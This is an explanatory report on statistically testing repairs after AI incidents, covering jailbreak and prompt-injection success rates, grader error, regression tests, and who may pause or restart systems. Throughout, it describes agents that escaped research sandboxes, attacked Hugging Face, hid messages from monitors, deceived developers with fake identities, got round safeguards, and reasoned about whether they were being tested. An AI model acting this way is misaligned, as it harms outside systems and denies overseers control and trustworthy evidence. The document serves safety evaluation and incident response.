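Sampling several answers to the same prompt raises a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

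Trials are even harder to count when an attack is adaptive. If a specialist makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. A second trial would need a different specialist to start from scratch.

### Risk under repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can send another message. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

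1 − (1 − p)^k.

At the overall success rate of 3%, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 46%. At the attachment rate of 13.3%, it is 94%.

The formula can be badly wrong when attempts are not independent. Suppose that 9 of the 300 variants always work and the other 291 never do. The average success rate is still 3%. An attacker who picks one variant at random and sends it 20 times succeeds only 3% of the time, while one who sends 20 different variants succeeds nearly half the time. Random sampling doesn't represent an adaptive attacker, who may do much better than either.

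The formula can overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed against real models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If all attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The shortfall suggests that some attacks were much harder to carry out than others. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the success rate against the newer Opus 5 rose from 0.2% on one attempt to 2.0% within 15, compared with the formula's prediction of about 3%.

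#### What studies of repeated sampling found

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of the problem. The researchers took 159 harmful requests and made random surface changes to each, such as altering the capitalisation, until the model complied or they reached a limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording, 41% when given up to 100 altered versions of each, and 78% when given up to 10,000. The models are now old, but two of the study's findings still matter for testing a repair.

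Varying a request helped much more than repeating it. With 500 attempts per request, altered text requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as unchanged ones in the three models compared. Testers who only replay the original incident could therefore greatly underestimate how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

When Hughes and colleagues sent the exact text of successful attacks again, it worked only about 30% of the time on average. If testers replay such an attack once after a repair, it will typically fail about 70% of the time even if the repair did nothing.

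Hughes and colleagues also found that the success rate rose with the number of attempts, roughly following a power law. For text, they could use the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Such forecasts are useful because few developers can run 10,000 attempts on every variant.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined why the simple formula fails. They made 100 attempts on each request and tried to predict what share of the requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Using each request's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gave an average error of 12.04 percentage points. Many requests that never succeed in 100 attempts have a success rate above zero but too small to show up in that many attempts. Their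 observed rate is zero, so the formula wrongly predicts that they will never succeed.

Their own method estimates how the rates are spread across requests, and it reduced the average error to 1.66 points. In its main form, the share of requests that succeed within N attempts is approximately

1 − (1 − S)(n/N)^α,

where S is the share that succeeded within the n attempts already made, and α, estimated from the same data, describes how quickly the remaining requests give way. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 84% should succeed within 1,000.

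Researchers still dispute how far such a curve can be trusted. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the exponent rises slowly as attempts accumulate, rather than staying constant. If so, a curve fitted to a few attempts would underestimate what an attacker who keeps trying can achieve. Biroli's alternative predicted results for 10,000 attempts from data on 100 or fewer, but he tested it only on five small open models. For now, a forecast well beyond ten times the number of attempts made is a rough guess.

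#### Forecasting rare failures in ordinary use

Repeated attempts also matter when nobody is attacking, because a popular product handles a huge number of requests. Each request has its own failure probability, so the chance of at least one failure among n requests is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Much of the risk often comes from the few requests most likely to produce a harmful output, and a small test may not include any of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probabilities for these requests by extrapolation. They first measured how likely each test request was to produce a harmful output. This distinguishes a request that fails once in 50 runs from one that fails once in a million, even if both pass when run once. They then converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). The highest score tends to rise linearly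 with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

One method used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. For a developer deciding whether a repair is good enough, a forecast that is too low is much more dangerous than one that is too high.

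Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer. The forecasts also assume that later requests resemble the test requests and that nobody adapts their requests to the model, so for the mail assistant they would be more useful for estimating accidental leaks than deliberate ones.

Newer methods try to measure very small probabilities directly. In importance sampling, researchers draw answers from an altered model that fails more often, then give each failure less weight to correct for the alteration. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can collapse if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of failure that matter in the original. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026)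 instead sample from the original model and put more effort into partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. Either approach could save a developer thousands of runs, but only for situations the developer has thought to test.

### Correcting for the grader

The testers have so far accepted the nine failures identified by a grader, here a program that reads each run. Graders can miss real failures or flag harmless runs. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless runs that it passes. Testers estimate both by having people label a sample of runs and comparing the grader's labels with theirs.

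The grader flags some real failures and some harmless runs, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI graders. Suppose the mail assistant's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The correction then lowers the observed rate of 3% to 0.01 / 0.88, or 1.1%. Even with a specificity of 98%, the grader produces about six false alarms in 300 mostly harmless runs.

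The corrected figure depends heavily on the grader's specificity. A specificity of 97% would make the figure zero, and 99% would make it 2.2%. If the testers had checked the grader on 100 harmless runs and found two false alarms, the 95% interval for its specificity would run from 93.0% to 99.4%, which is far too wide to determine the corrected figure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 100%.

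The correction also assumes that the grader is equally accurate on every family. Applied separately to attachments and to everything else, it gives failure rates of 12.9% and −1.8%, and a negative rate is impossible. The most likely explanations are that the grader raises fewer false alarms on ordinary messages than on attachments, or that its overall specificity is above 98%. Only nine runs were flagged, so the testers should read all of them. They should also read a random sample of the runs that passed, because the grader may have missed real failures.

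Missed failures matter most when the grader reports none. In *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 study of AI graders checking customer-service-style transactions, the grader flagged nothing in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula can't recover missed failures from a count of zero, but testers can still divide the upper bound by the grader's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches. For the 40 clean replays, the upper bound rises from 7.2% to 8.0% if the grader catches 90% of failures, and to 36% if it catches only a fifth of them.

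False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. A grader with 98% specificity will wrongly report at least one success in 20 harmless attempts about a third of the time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests to an old Llama 2 model 100 times without any jailbreak. A grader that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes. Another language model, which also judged how specific and convincing each answer was, counted 25.

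### What a report of a repair should state

Developers rarely publish enough to support these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about advanced models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests. Anthropic disclosed more than most in a report on its browser agent. It stated that an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment and that each success rate was based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

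The mail assistant's developer can claim that the filter greatly reduces the original leak, but not that it covers attachments. To let others check this, a report would need to include the following:

| Item | For the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| Runs | 40 replays of each version, and one run on each of 300 variants, with the numbers fixed in advance |
| Variants | How many different ideas the 300 contain, who wrote them, and whether the developer saw any before finishing the filter |
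| Families | 8 failures among 60 attachments, 1 among 240 other variants |
| Attempts allowed | One per variant, with no chance to learn from a failure |
| Grader error | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 98%, and the number of human-labelled runs behind each figure |
| Interval | Up to 7.2% for the original invitation, 1.6% to 5.6% for all variants and 6.9% to 24.2% for attachments, before correcting for the grader or for near-copies |

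## Turning an incident into lasting tests

A repair may stop working after a change to the model, its instructions or its tools. To catch this, the developer turns the replays and variants from the investigation into tests that staff can rerun for years, even if they never heard of the incident. Suppose the mail assistant's developer has since extended the filter to attachments, where most of the remaining leaks occurred, and wants the protection to last.

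### Building the tests

The developer first removes private data and dangerous detail. For the mail assistant, the dummy file and address from the replays already do this. After a hacking incident, the developer would also leave out the working attack and plant a simpler flaw. Realistic replacements are better than deletions, because a model may behave differently if a file is empty or named something like "test_salaries". Agents can learn a lot from small traces. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sealed environment with some countermeasures. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

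Testers then rebuild the situation in a setting where the agent can do no harm. They can run real software with no outside connection, or have another language model make up the reply to each of the agent's actions. Real software may contain mistakes that change the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy, a practice company network built by UK AISI, gave models an easier starting position than the institute had intended. With made-up replies, the agent's actions can't reach a real person, but the agent may detect that the replies are wrong. For the mail assistant, the isolated copy from the replays is enough.

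The testers next write down exactly what counts as a failure. The mail assistant fails if it tries to send the file, or any salary in it, to someone its user did not name, even if another safeguard blocks the message. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a test with a similar rule. A second model, called Auto-review, checks some of a coding agent's commands and blocks unsafe ones. Each run of the test begins just after a block. The agent passes if it stops or finds a safer way to do the task, and fails if it retries a similar command or tries to get round the check.

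A grading rule can also check for the original failure separately from other failures of the same kind. To measure factual errors, OpenAI uses conversations, stripped of identifying details, in which people reported a mistake by an earlier model. It records separately whether the new model repeats that mistake and whether it makes any mistake. The program that grades the test should not be the monitor that protects the product, because the test would then miss the same failures as the monitor.

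Before relying on the test, the testers check that the unrepaired assistant fails it and that the repaired assistant handles harmless controls normally. One control is the original invitation without the hidden sentence, and another asks guests to confirm their meal choice. The WebKit test from 2013 didn't fail when the flaw came back by another route, which shows why testing the unrepaired version matters. The mail assistant's testers can recreate that version by switching off the filter. If the repair had changed the model's weights, they would have to keep the old model, which isn't always possible. OpenAI, for example, locked away the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

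The variants come from the earlier search, but testers should keep failed attacks as well as successful ones. A set of only successful attacks makes the old version look worse than it is and its successor look better. OpenAI's fixed collection of jailbreak prompts has this bias because attacking models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models. The company warns that the older models' low scores do not represent ordinary use. Testers can reduce the bias by sampling variants from the description of the class, whether or not they worked, and by measuring the old version again on the finished set.

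Finally, the testers keep some variants private so that nobody can train on them. Half the prompts in OpenAI's jailbreak collection came from an attacking model that the company had not used to produce training data. For the mail assistant, someone outside the team that maintains the filter could hold the private variants and report only the score. If that person has to show the team a variant to explain a failure, that variant is no longer private and needs replacing.

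### Passing, rerunning and retiring

The developer also has to decide in advance how many failures it will accept. Requiring zero failures would often block a release for no good reason. Suppose the mail assistant has 300 attachment tests, its true failure rate after the repair is 0.5%, and results are independent. The table compares this assistant with a later version whose failure rate has risen again to 3%.

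| Failures allowed in 300 tests | Chance that the unchanged assistant passes (0.5%) | Chance that the weakened assistant passes (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 81% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 98% | 5% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 20% |

Allowing four failures is a reasonable compromise here. Staff should still read every failure, because one leaked salary file may justify stopping a release that has passed. Each type of content needs its own threshold, since a single threshold for the whole set could have hidden the original weakness in attachments.

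The developer has to rerun the tests after every change to the model, the instructions or the tools, but can run just 20 replays after each small change and keep the full set for releases. If the original fault came back in full, the assistant would leak in about 30% of replays, and the chance of 20 clean replays would be less than one in a thousand. UK AISI has published a tool called optstop that reduces the number of runs in a similar way, by continuing where results are uncertain and stopping where estimates are already precise or stable.

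A test that every model passes no longer helps to compare models. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt injection tests for this reason. In regression testing, however, the developer wants the model to keep passing. The developer can leave such a test out of comparisons and keep running a small sample of it, provided the unrepaired version of the model still fails.

When a test's success rate no longer distinguishes between systems, a second measure sometimes can. On Zero Energy, which tests hacking ability and did not come from an incident, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. But Help Net Security reports that the median time fell from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. For the mail assistant, the second measure could be the number of attempts an attacker needs.

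### Fixing the harness

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test in which infrastructure attacks fell more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. A result from such a test means little without a description of the harness.

Suppose a model compromises infrastructure in 50% of runs in a bare harness and 0.5% of runs in the production harness. Forty runs in the bare harness would produce about 20 failures. Forty in the production harness would probably produce none, as would forty runs there of a model that failed a tenth as often. The bare harness therefore makes it much easier to see whether the model itself has improved, though the production harness shows what users are likely to experience.

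The harness can also change how large the difference between two models appears. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace applications where ambiguous instructions could lead to harm, such as an unauthorised purchase. Without instructions about when to ask for approval, Sol produced a harmful outcome in 18.8% of tests and Astra in 3.4%. With those instructions, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol was therefore 5.5 times as likely as Astra to cause harm without the instructions and 2.7 times as likely with them.

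A developer can run the tests in two set-ups. A bare harness that stays the same for years allows comparisons between models, while the current product harness provides evidence about the next release. When the product harness changes, the developer has to run the old model in the new harness too, or they may credit the repair with an improvement that came from the harness.

### What such tests have found

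In its July account of its long-running model, OpenAI made the broadest claim for evaluations derived from incidents. It built adversarial tests from the failures it had observed, and stressed that a useful test should match real sessions in content and length. OpenAI reported that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour once the model was in use, but gave no figures. It had also added a monitor and given users more control over sessions, so even a measured improvement would have been hard to attribute to the work guided by the tests.

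OpenAI published more detail about a test it developed after the Hugging Face incident. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding infrastructure, where the agent was not supposed to look. Reaching this copy takes about as much work as solving one of the easier tasks. The agent should leave it alone, even if its legitimate attempts keep failing.

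At the highest reasoning effort and without production safeguards, Sol substantially attacked the planted infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task legitimately in 1.3% of runs. A related test gives an agent access to a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Sol followed them in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that the first test covers only two planted services, and that the designers of the second test repeatedly revised it to provoke the behaviour.

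#### UK AISI's supply-chain test

UK AISI also tested Astra before its release, with a less reassuring result. It based the test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. OpenAI doesn't name those cases in its description of the test. UK AISI's own July runs are an obvious candidate, because an agent in them tried to slip malicious code into a public project, but neither OpenAI's description nor press coverage of the results explicitly connects them to the test.

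The two situations are alike. In July, according to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks agents could attack and named several systems they could not, and internet access was on so that agents could download tools. In the new test, an agent faces a difficult hacking challenge that earlier attempts have failed to solve, and internet access appears to have been left on incidentally. Other language models simulate everything the agent reaches, so it can't touch a real system.

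Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports results that UK AISI published on 28 September. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. OpenAI's system card, first published earlier that month, gives a lower rate for Astra of 12% (60 of 499 runs). Neither source explains the difference.

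Astra and Sol thus rank in opposite orders on the two post-incident tests. One possible reason is that Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. When UK AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, Astra attacked in only 2 of 500 runs.

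Unclear limits can't be the whole explanation, because Astra left the planted infrastructure alone in OpenAI's test, where nothing explicitly forbade attacking it either. Testers could add the same automated reply to OpenAI's test and see whether Astra still leaves the infrastructure alone. A developer who had used only one of the two tests would have misjudged how the models compare on this kind of failure.

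### Why a good score can mislead

#### Training on the test

A test score loses much of its value if the developer trained the model on the test or close copies. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target its planted-infrastructure test or to reproduce the incident. It did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions across other tasks, and the test should detect whether the model learned to avoid such behaviour more generally.

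Two other tests are stronger evidence, because OpenAI wrote them after Astra's training finished. In the Auto-review test, Sol tried to get round a refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other test, the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the work environment, and Sol tried to get round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These tests will be weaker evidence about Astra's successors if OpenAI uses them to decide how to train those models.

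Monitors can also perform better on an incident because they were tuned on it. OpenAI reported that its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they entered Hugging Face's systems. But its investigators had also used what they learned from the incident to make their monitor better at catching those types of behaviour. If the current monitoring includes those improvements, its success on this incident is weak evidence of how it would have performed on an unfamiliar one.

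#### Recognising the incident

Journalists and researchers have written at length about the Hugging Face attack, so later models will probably be trained on accounts of it. A model given an unsolvable hacking task alongside a vulnerable software service may recognise the incident and infer how the testers want it to behave. Changing the names and the type of service makes this less likely, but the model may still recognise the test from its structure.

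OpenAI looks for signs of this by counting the runs in which a model's chain of thought discusses how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. It says tests that prompt this reasoning can be treated much like ones the model saw in training. The reasoning was significantly more common in the planted-infrastructure test than in simulations of ordinary coding work. Astra's was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol's also covered the trap itself. The method can detect only what the model writes down, and OpenAI found that Astra includes less incriminating information in its reasoning than Sol does.

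Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo had only three days for testing and did not regard low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

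A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or attack because it thinks its environment is simulated. UK AISI doesn't yet know how much the belief that nothing was real contributed to Astra's attacks, since Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If Astra attacks only when it has good reason to think the targets are fake, the result is much weaker evidence of real danger. But models in earlier incidents wrongly decided that real systems were simulated, so the same reasoning could still cause harm outside a test.

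#### Looking only backwards

Tests built from past incidents also miss whatever those incidents didn't involve. The verification engineer found that OpenAI's public tests for its Model Spec had no prompts for the clause on implicitly delegated authority, the four clauses on controlling and reporting side effects, or the two on confirming before an irreversible action. OpenAI's internal tests may cover some of these.

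A test for the GitHub posting alone would fill one of these gaps. A developer who responds to the incident by counting the tests for every related rule would find the other gaps before a model breaks the untested rules. The developer also has to count tests for situations that the rules don't cover. OpenAI noticed in internal testing that agents working for the same user in the same coding harness sometimes communicated with one another, and acknowledges that none of its new measurements of communication between agents captures this.

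UK AISI concluded from its Astra test that information from past incidents is valuable for assessing a model, but that a full assessment also requires finding failures no earlier model has shown. It called this an urgent and open technical question. For jailbreaks, OpenAI does both by rerunning attacks from earlier testing periods and then using its latest automated attackers to look for new ones.

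### Patches and underlying problems

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI at thezvi, raised a more fundamental objection in response to OpenAI's July account. He argued that releasing models in small steps can work if the developer uses each failure to find the underlying problem, but that a developer who keeps patching marginal issues is "sitting on a time bomb". He doubted that the long-running model had broken out of its restrictions because it forgot an instruction. He thought it prioritized finishing the task over what its user wanted, and that the repairs mostly caught its attempts without changing that priority.

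If Mowshowitz is right, more capable models will keep finding exits that nobody has blocked. He also said further training might teach such a model to hide its misbehaviour. Tests based on incidents could make this worse, because a developer can improve its score by suppressing the symptoms the tests measure.

OpenAI accepts part of this. In August it said that future incidents may not resemble the one at Hugging Face, and that it was prioritising general techniques that also work against unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour. Its training plans include rewarding models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, which addresses a reason for cheating as well as particular ways of cheating.

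Held-out tests can show whether such techniques work. The tests OpenAI wrote after training Astra count attempts to get round a restriction, whether or not a safeguard would have caught them. Mowshowitz wanted the number of attempts to fall, and it did. The drop is hard to explain as the effect of a patch for one incident, although Astra still got round nearly a fifth of the warnings.

Evidence from ordinary work is more mixed. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and simulated how Sol and Astra would have continued them. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a fall of 53%. However, it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for login credentials, and agents had used credentials they found online to get into Hugging Face. Some of the overall fall could also reflect Astra's less revealing reasoning, because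 the monitor used the models' chains of thought to detect misbehaviour.

UK AISI's test is the best evidence for the objection. Astra did much better than Sol on the tests OpenAI built after the incident, but it attacked more often than Sol in UK AISI's simulation, a different situation that also combined a very hard task with a tempting way around it. The simulation may have exaggerated the problem, but we would expect this result if training had removed some forms of a tendency and left others.

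Developers could investigate this over a longer period by copying Stone's count of exploited flaws that were variants of patched ones. Each developer could classify its new incidents by suspected root cause and publish the share that belong to a class it had previously reported as repaired. If that share stayed high from one model to the next, the patches would not be fixing the underlying causes, even if each model scored well on the tests from earlier incidents.

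## Who does the testing, and who decides that use may resume

Much of the work described so far happens while a system is offline and people are waiting to use it again. This pressure gives testers a reason to skip steps and the developer a reason to accept weak evidence. The developer should therefore decide before an incident what order the work will follow and who may restart the system.

### The order of work

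For the mail assistant, the work might run as follows:

1. **Contain.** The developer stops the assistant from sending anything outside the company.
2. **Preserve evidence.** Staff copy the logs, the invitation, the harness and the exact model version before anyone changes them.
3. **Make a temporary repair.** A simple rule makes the assistant ask its user before it attaches any file.
4. **Test it.** Testers replay the leak and try a few variants, to decide whether limited use is safe.
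5. **Make a lasting repair.** The developer trains the filter on all outside content.
6. **Test again.** This round includes held-out variants, adaptive attackers and harmless mail.
7. **Resume in stages.** The assistant first summarises mail, then sends messages within the company, then sends them outside.

Containing a system can conflict with preserving evidence, because the quickest way to contain it is often to wipe or rebuild it. When OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken over its internal package service, it took the service offline and saved a copy of its storage before repairing it. The rebuild cleared the agents' message board, and the early messages would probably have been lost without that copy.

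Later evidence was less secure. Wijk and colleagues studied a copy of the main message board dating from 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained enough control of the service that they could probably have edited or deleted messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had done so, but they couldn't rule it out.

In early July, OpenAI seems to have skipped the fourth step. Its account of 5 and 6 July lists several repairs and a report to the vendor, but no attempt to break out of the repaired service before testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. They found it in about a day, so the same models might well have found it before testing resumed if OpenAI had had them attack a sealed copy of the service.

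The response on 20 July was much stricter. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, the hacking test, from running. It removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and at first denied the research environment's workloads all outbound network access. It then required a separate decision before each type of work could resume.

Even so, containment took longer than it first appeared to. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July they shut down another version, which had been running with little traffic. A developer can't stop a model quickly without an up-to-date list of where it is running.

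### Who may stop a system

OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue on 27 June after they had traced the alarm to agents that were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule the company has since adopted. A likely breach of a critical security boundary now triggers an alert to safety, security and research staff, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Under this rule, the June responders would have had to stop the test because the activity was real, but only if the alert had received the highest rating. The alert came from a tool that had detected a network scan, and such a scan might not receive the highest rating today either.

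The 30 minutes begin when staff receive the alert. OpenAI aims to send it within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting the activity, so an agent could continue for about an hour. In the Hugging Face attack, agents took just under 13 hours to go from one machine to administrative control across several clusters, and a pause after one hour would have prevented most of that. But an hour was long enough for 15 outside systems to install Mythos 5's malicious package. OpenAI is working on controls that would end a test if nobody answers the alert.

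OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Unnecessary pauses also cause disruption, which is easier to tolerate in research than in a product people depend on. The mail assistant's developer can reduce this disruption by building separate switches, so that an engineer can turn off outgoing mail without turning off summaries.

### Who may restart it, and on what evidence

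One person should be able to stop a system, but restarting it should take several. A mistaken stop usually costs some time, whereas a mistaken restart can repeat the incident. For the mail assistant, the developer might write down rules such as these:

| Decision | Who may take it | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off outgoing mail | Any engineer on call | A credible report that the assistant sent private data |
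| Allow summaries again | Heads of security and product together | The assistant can't send anything, and the temporary repair passes the replays |
| Allow outgoing mail again | Both of them, and someone outside the product team | At most four failures in 300 attachment tests, limits for other content, an adaptive attack of an agreed length, and normal handling of harmless mail |

Before testing begins, the developer needs to decide how many failed tests it will accept. Otherwise, if the assistant fails five attachment tests after a month offline, someone will argue that five is an acceptable number.

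OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, advises management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety practices. Management still weighs the group's advice against the downsides of delay, which OpenAI describes as great.

The evidence needs to cover the model's behaviour as well as the barriers around it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Before restarting its largest training run, OpenAI used smaller runs to check how its models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

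### Internal teams, contractors and independent bodies

The people best placed to test a repair are often those with most to gain from a good result:

| Testers | Access | Expertise | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Usually the fullest, including the model's reasoning and the design of the repair | Know the system well, but may share its designers' assumptions | Their employer loses time and money while the system is off |
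| Contractor | Set by the contract | Specialist skills, often from work with several developers | Wants more work, and may have built part of what failed |
| Independent body | Set by the developer or by law | Can compare developers, but must learn each system | Gains little from a restart, but may need the developer's goodwill |

Two statements by OpenAI show why the last column matters. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said that, in preliminary experiments, a review system used in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Six days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it believed its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. The second claim is stronger, and OpenAI made it while preparing to release Astra. Further tests may support that claim, but an outside tester would have had less reason to make it.

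Contractors can have a different kind of conflict of interest. Irregular, which supplied the environments in Anthropic's three incidents, knew those environments well, but searching them for faults would also have meant judging its own work.

Outsiders can find serious flaws with very little access. Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* describes how researchers from the security start-up Hacktron AI, taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty, got into an employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code repository with help from Anthropic's Claude. They reported the flaws, and OpenAI fixed them. But outsiders would have found it much harder to work out why agents had attacked Hugging Face, because that required the agents' own records.

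#### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI gave such records to two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It first invited them for two days at the end of July and provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data and noted that it was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and on the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. In six days on site, the investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

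The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the later attack on its own infrastructure. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether the planned repairs were adequate. The investigation is therefore good evidence about what the agents did and why, but it didn't test the repairs.

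Wijk and colleagues disclosed their dependence on OpenAI. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

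A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted neutral investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access the NTSB has to transport accidents. The commenter suggested that the law might have to compel this for severe incidents. Investigators would then not have to rely on companies' goodwill, although companies might then share less than the law required them to record.

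*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, also on LessWrong, complains that OpenAI's technical report quotes almost none of the reasoning of the agents or of OpenAI's employees. OpenAI's accompanying post does quote the agents. The omission of the employees' reasoning is more serious, because it might explain why they let the test continue in June.

Independent bodies can also see patterns across companies. The Decoder describes a May 2026 METR report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A single developer would have struggled to collect these incidents.

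METR and Redwood later came closer to testing OpenAI's defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Outsiders who find a flaw should also be able to attack the repair, because they know how they would try to get round it.

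### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It fairly quickly restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one, giving priority to safety research. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while staff hardened and red-teamed the research environment.

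OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. About three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after that pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company used its strongest models to red-team the strengthened environment. The Straits Times reports that these tests found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed.

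The restart in early July followed two days of repairs and failed within about a day. The 28 August restart followed weeks of hardening and testing, and the next reported escape came about three weeks later. This is only weak evidence that testing before a restart helps, because OpenAI had also changed its network and monitoring and was running different models, and the effect of the red-teaming can't be separated from those changes using the dates alone.

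The September incident doesn't prove that the August tests were poor, either. Someone may have introduced the configuration error after the tests, or the tests may not have covered the part of the environment that contained it. The model that escaped may also have been unrelated to the run that restarted on 28 August.

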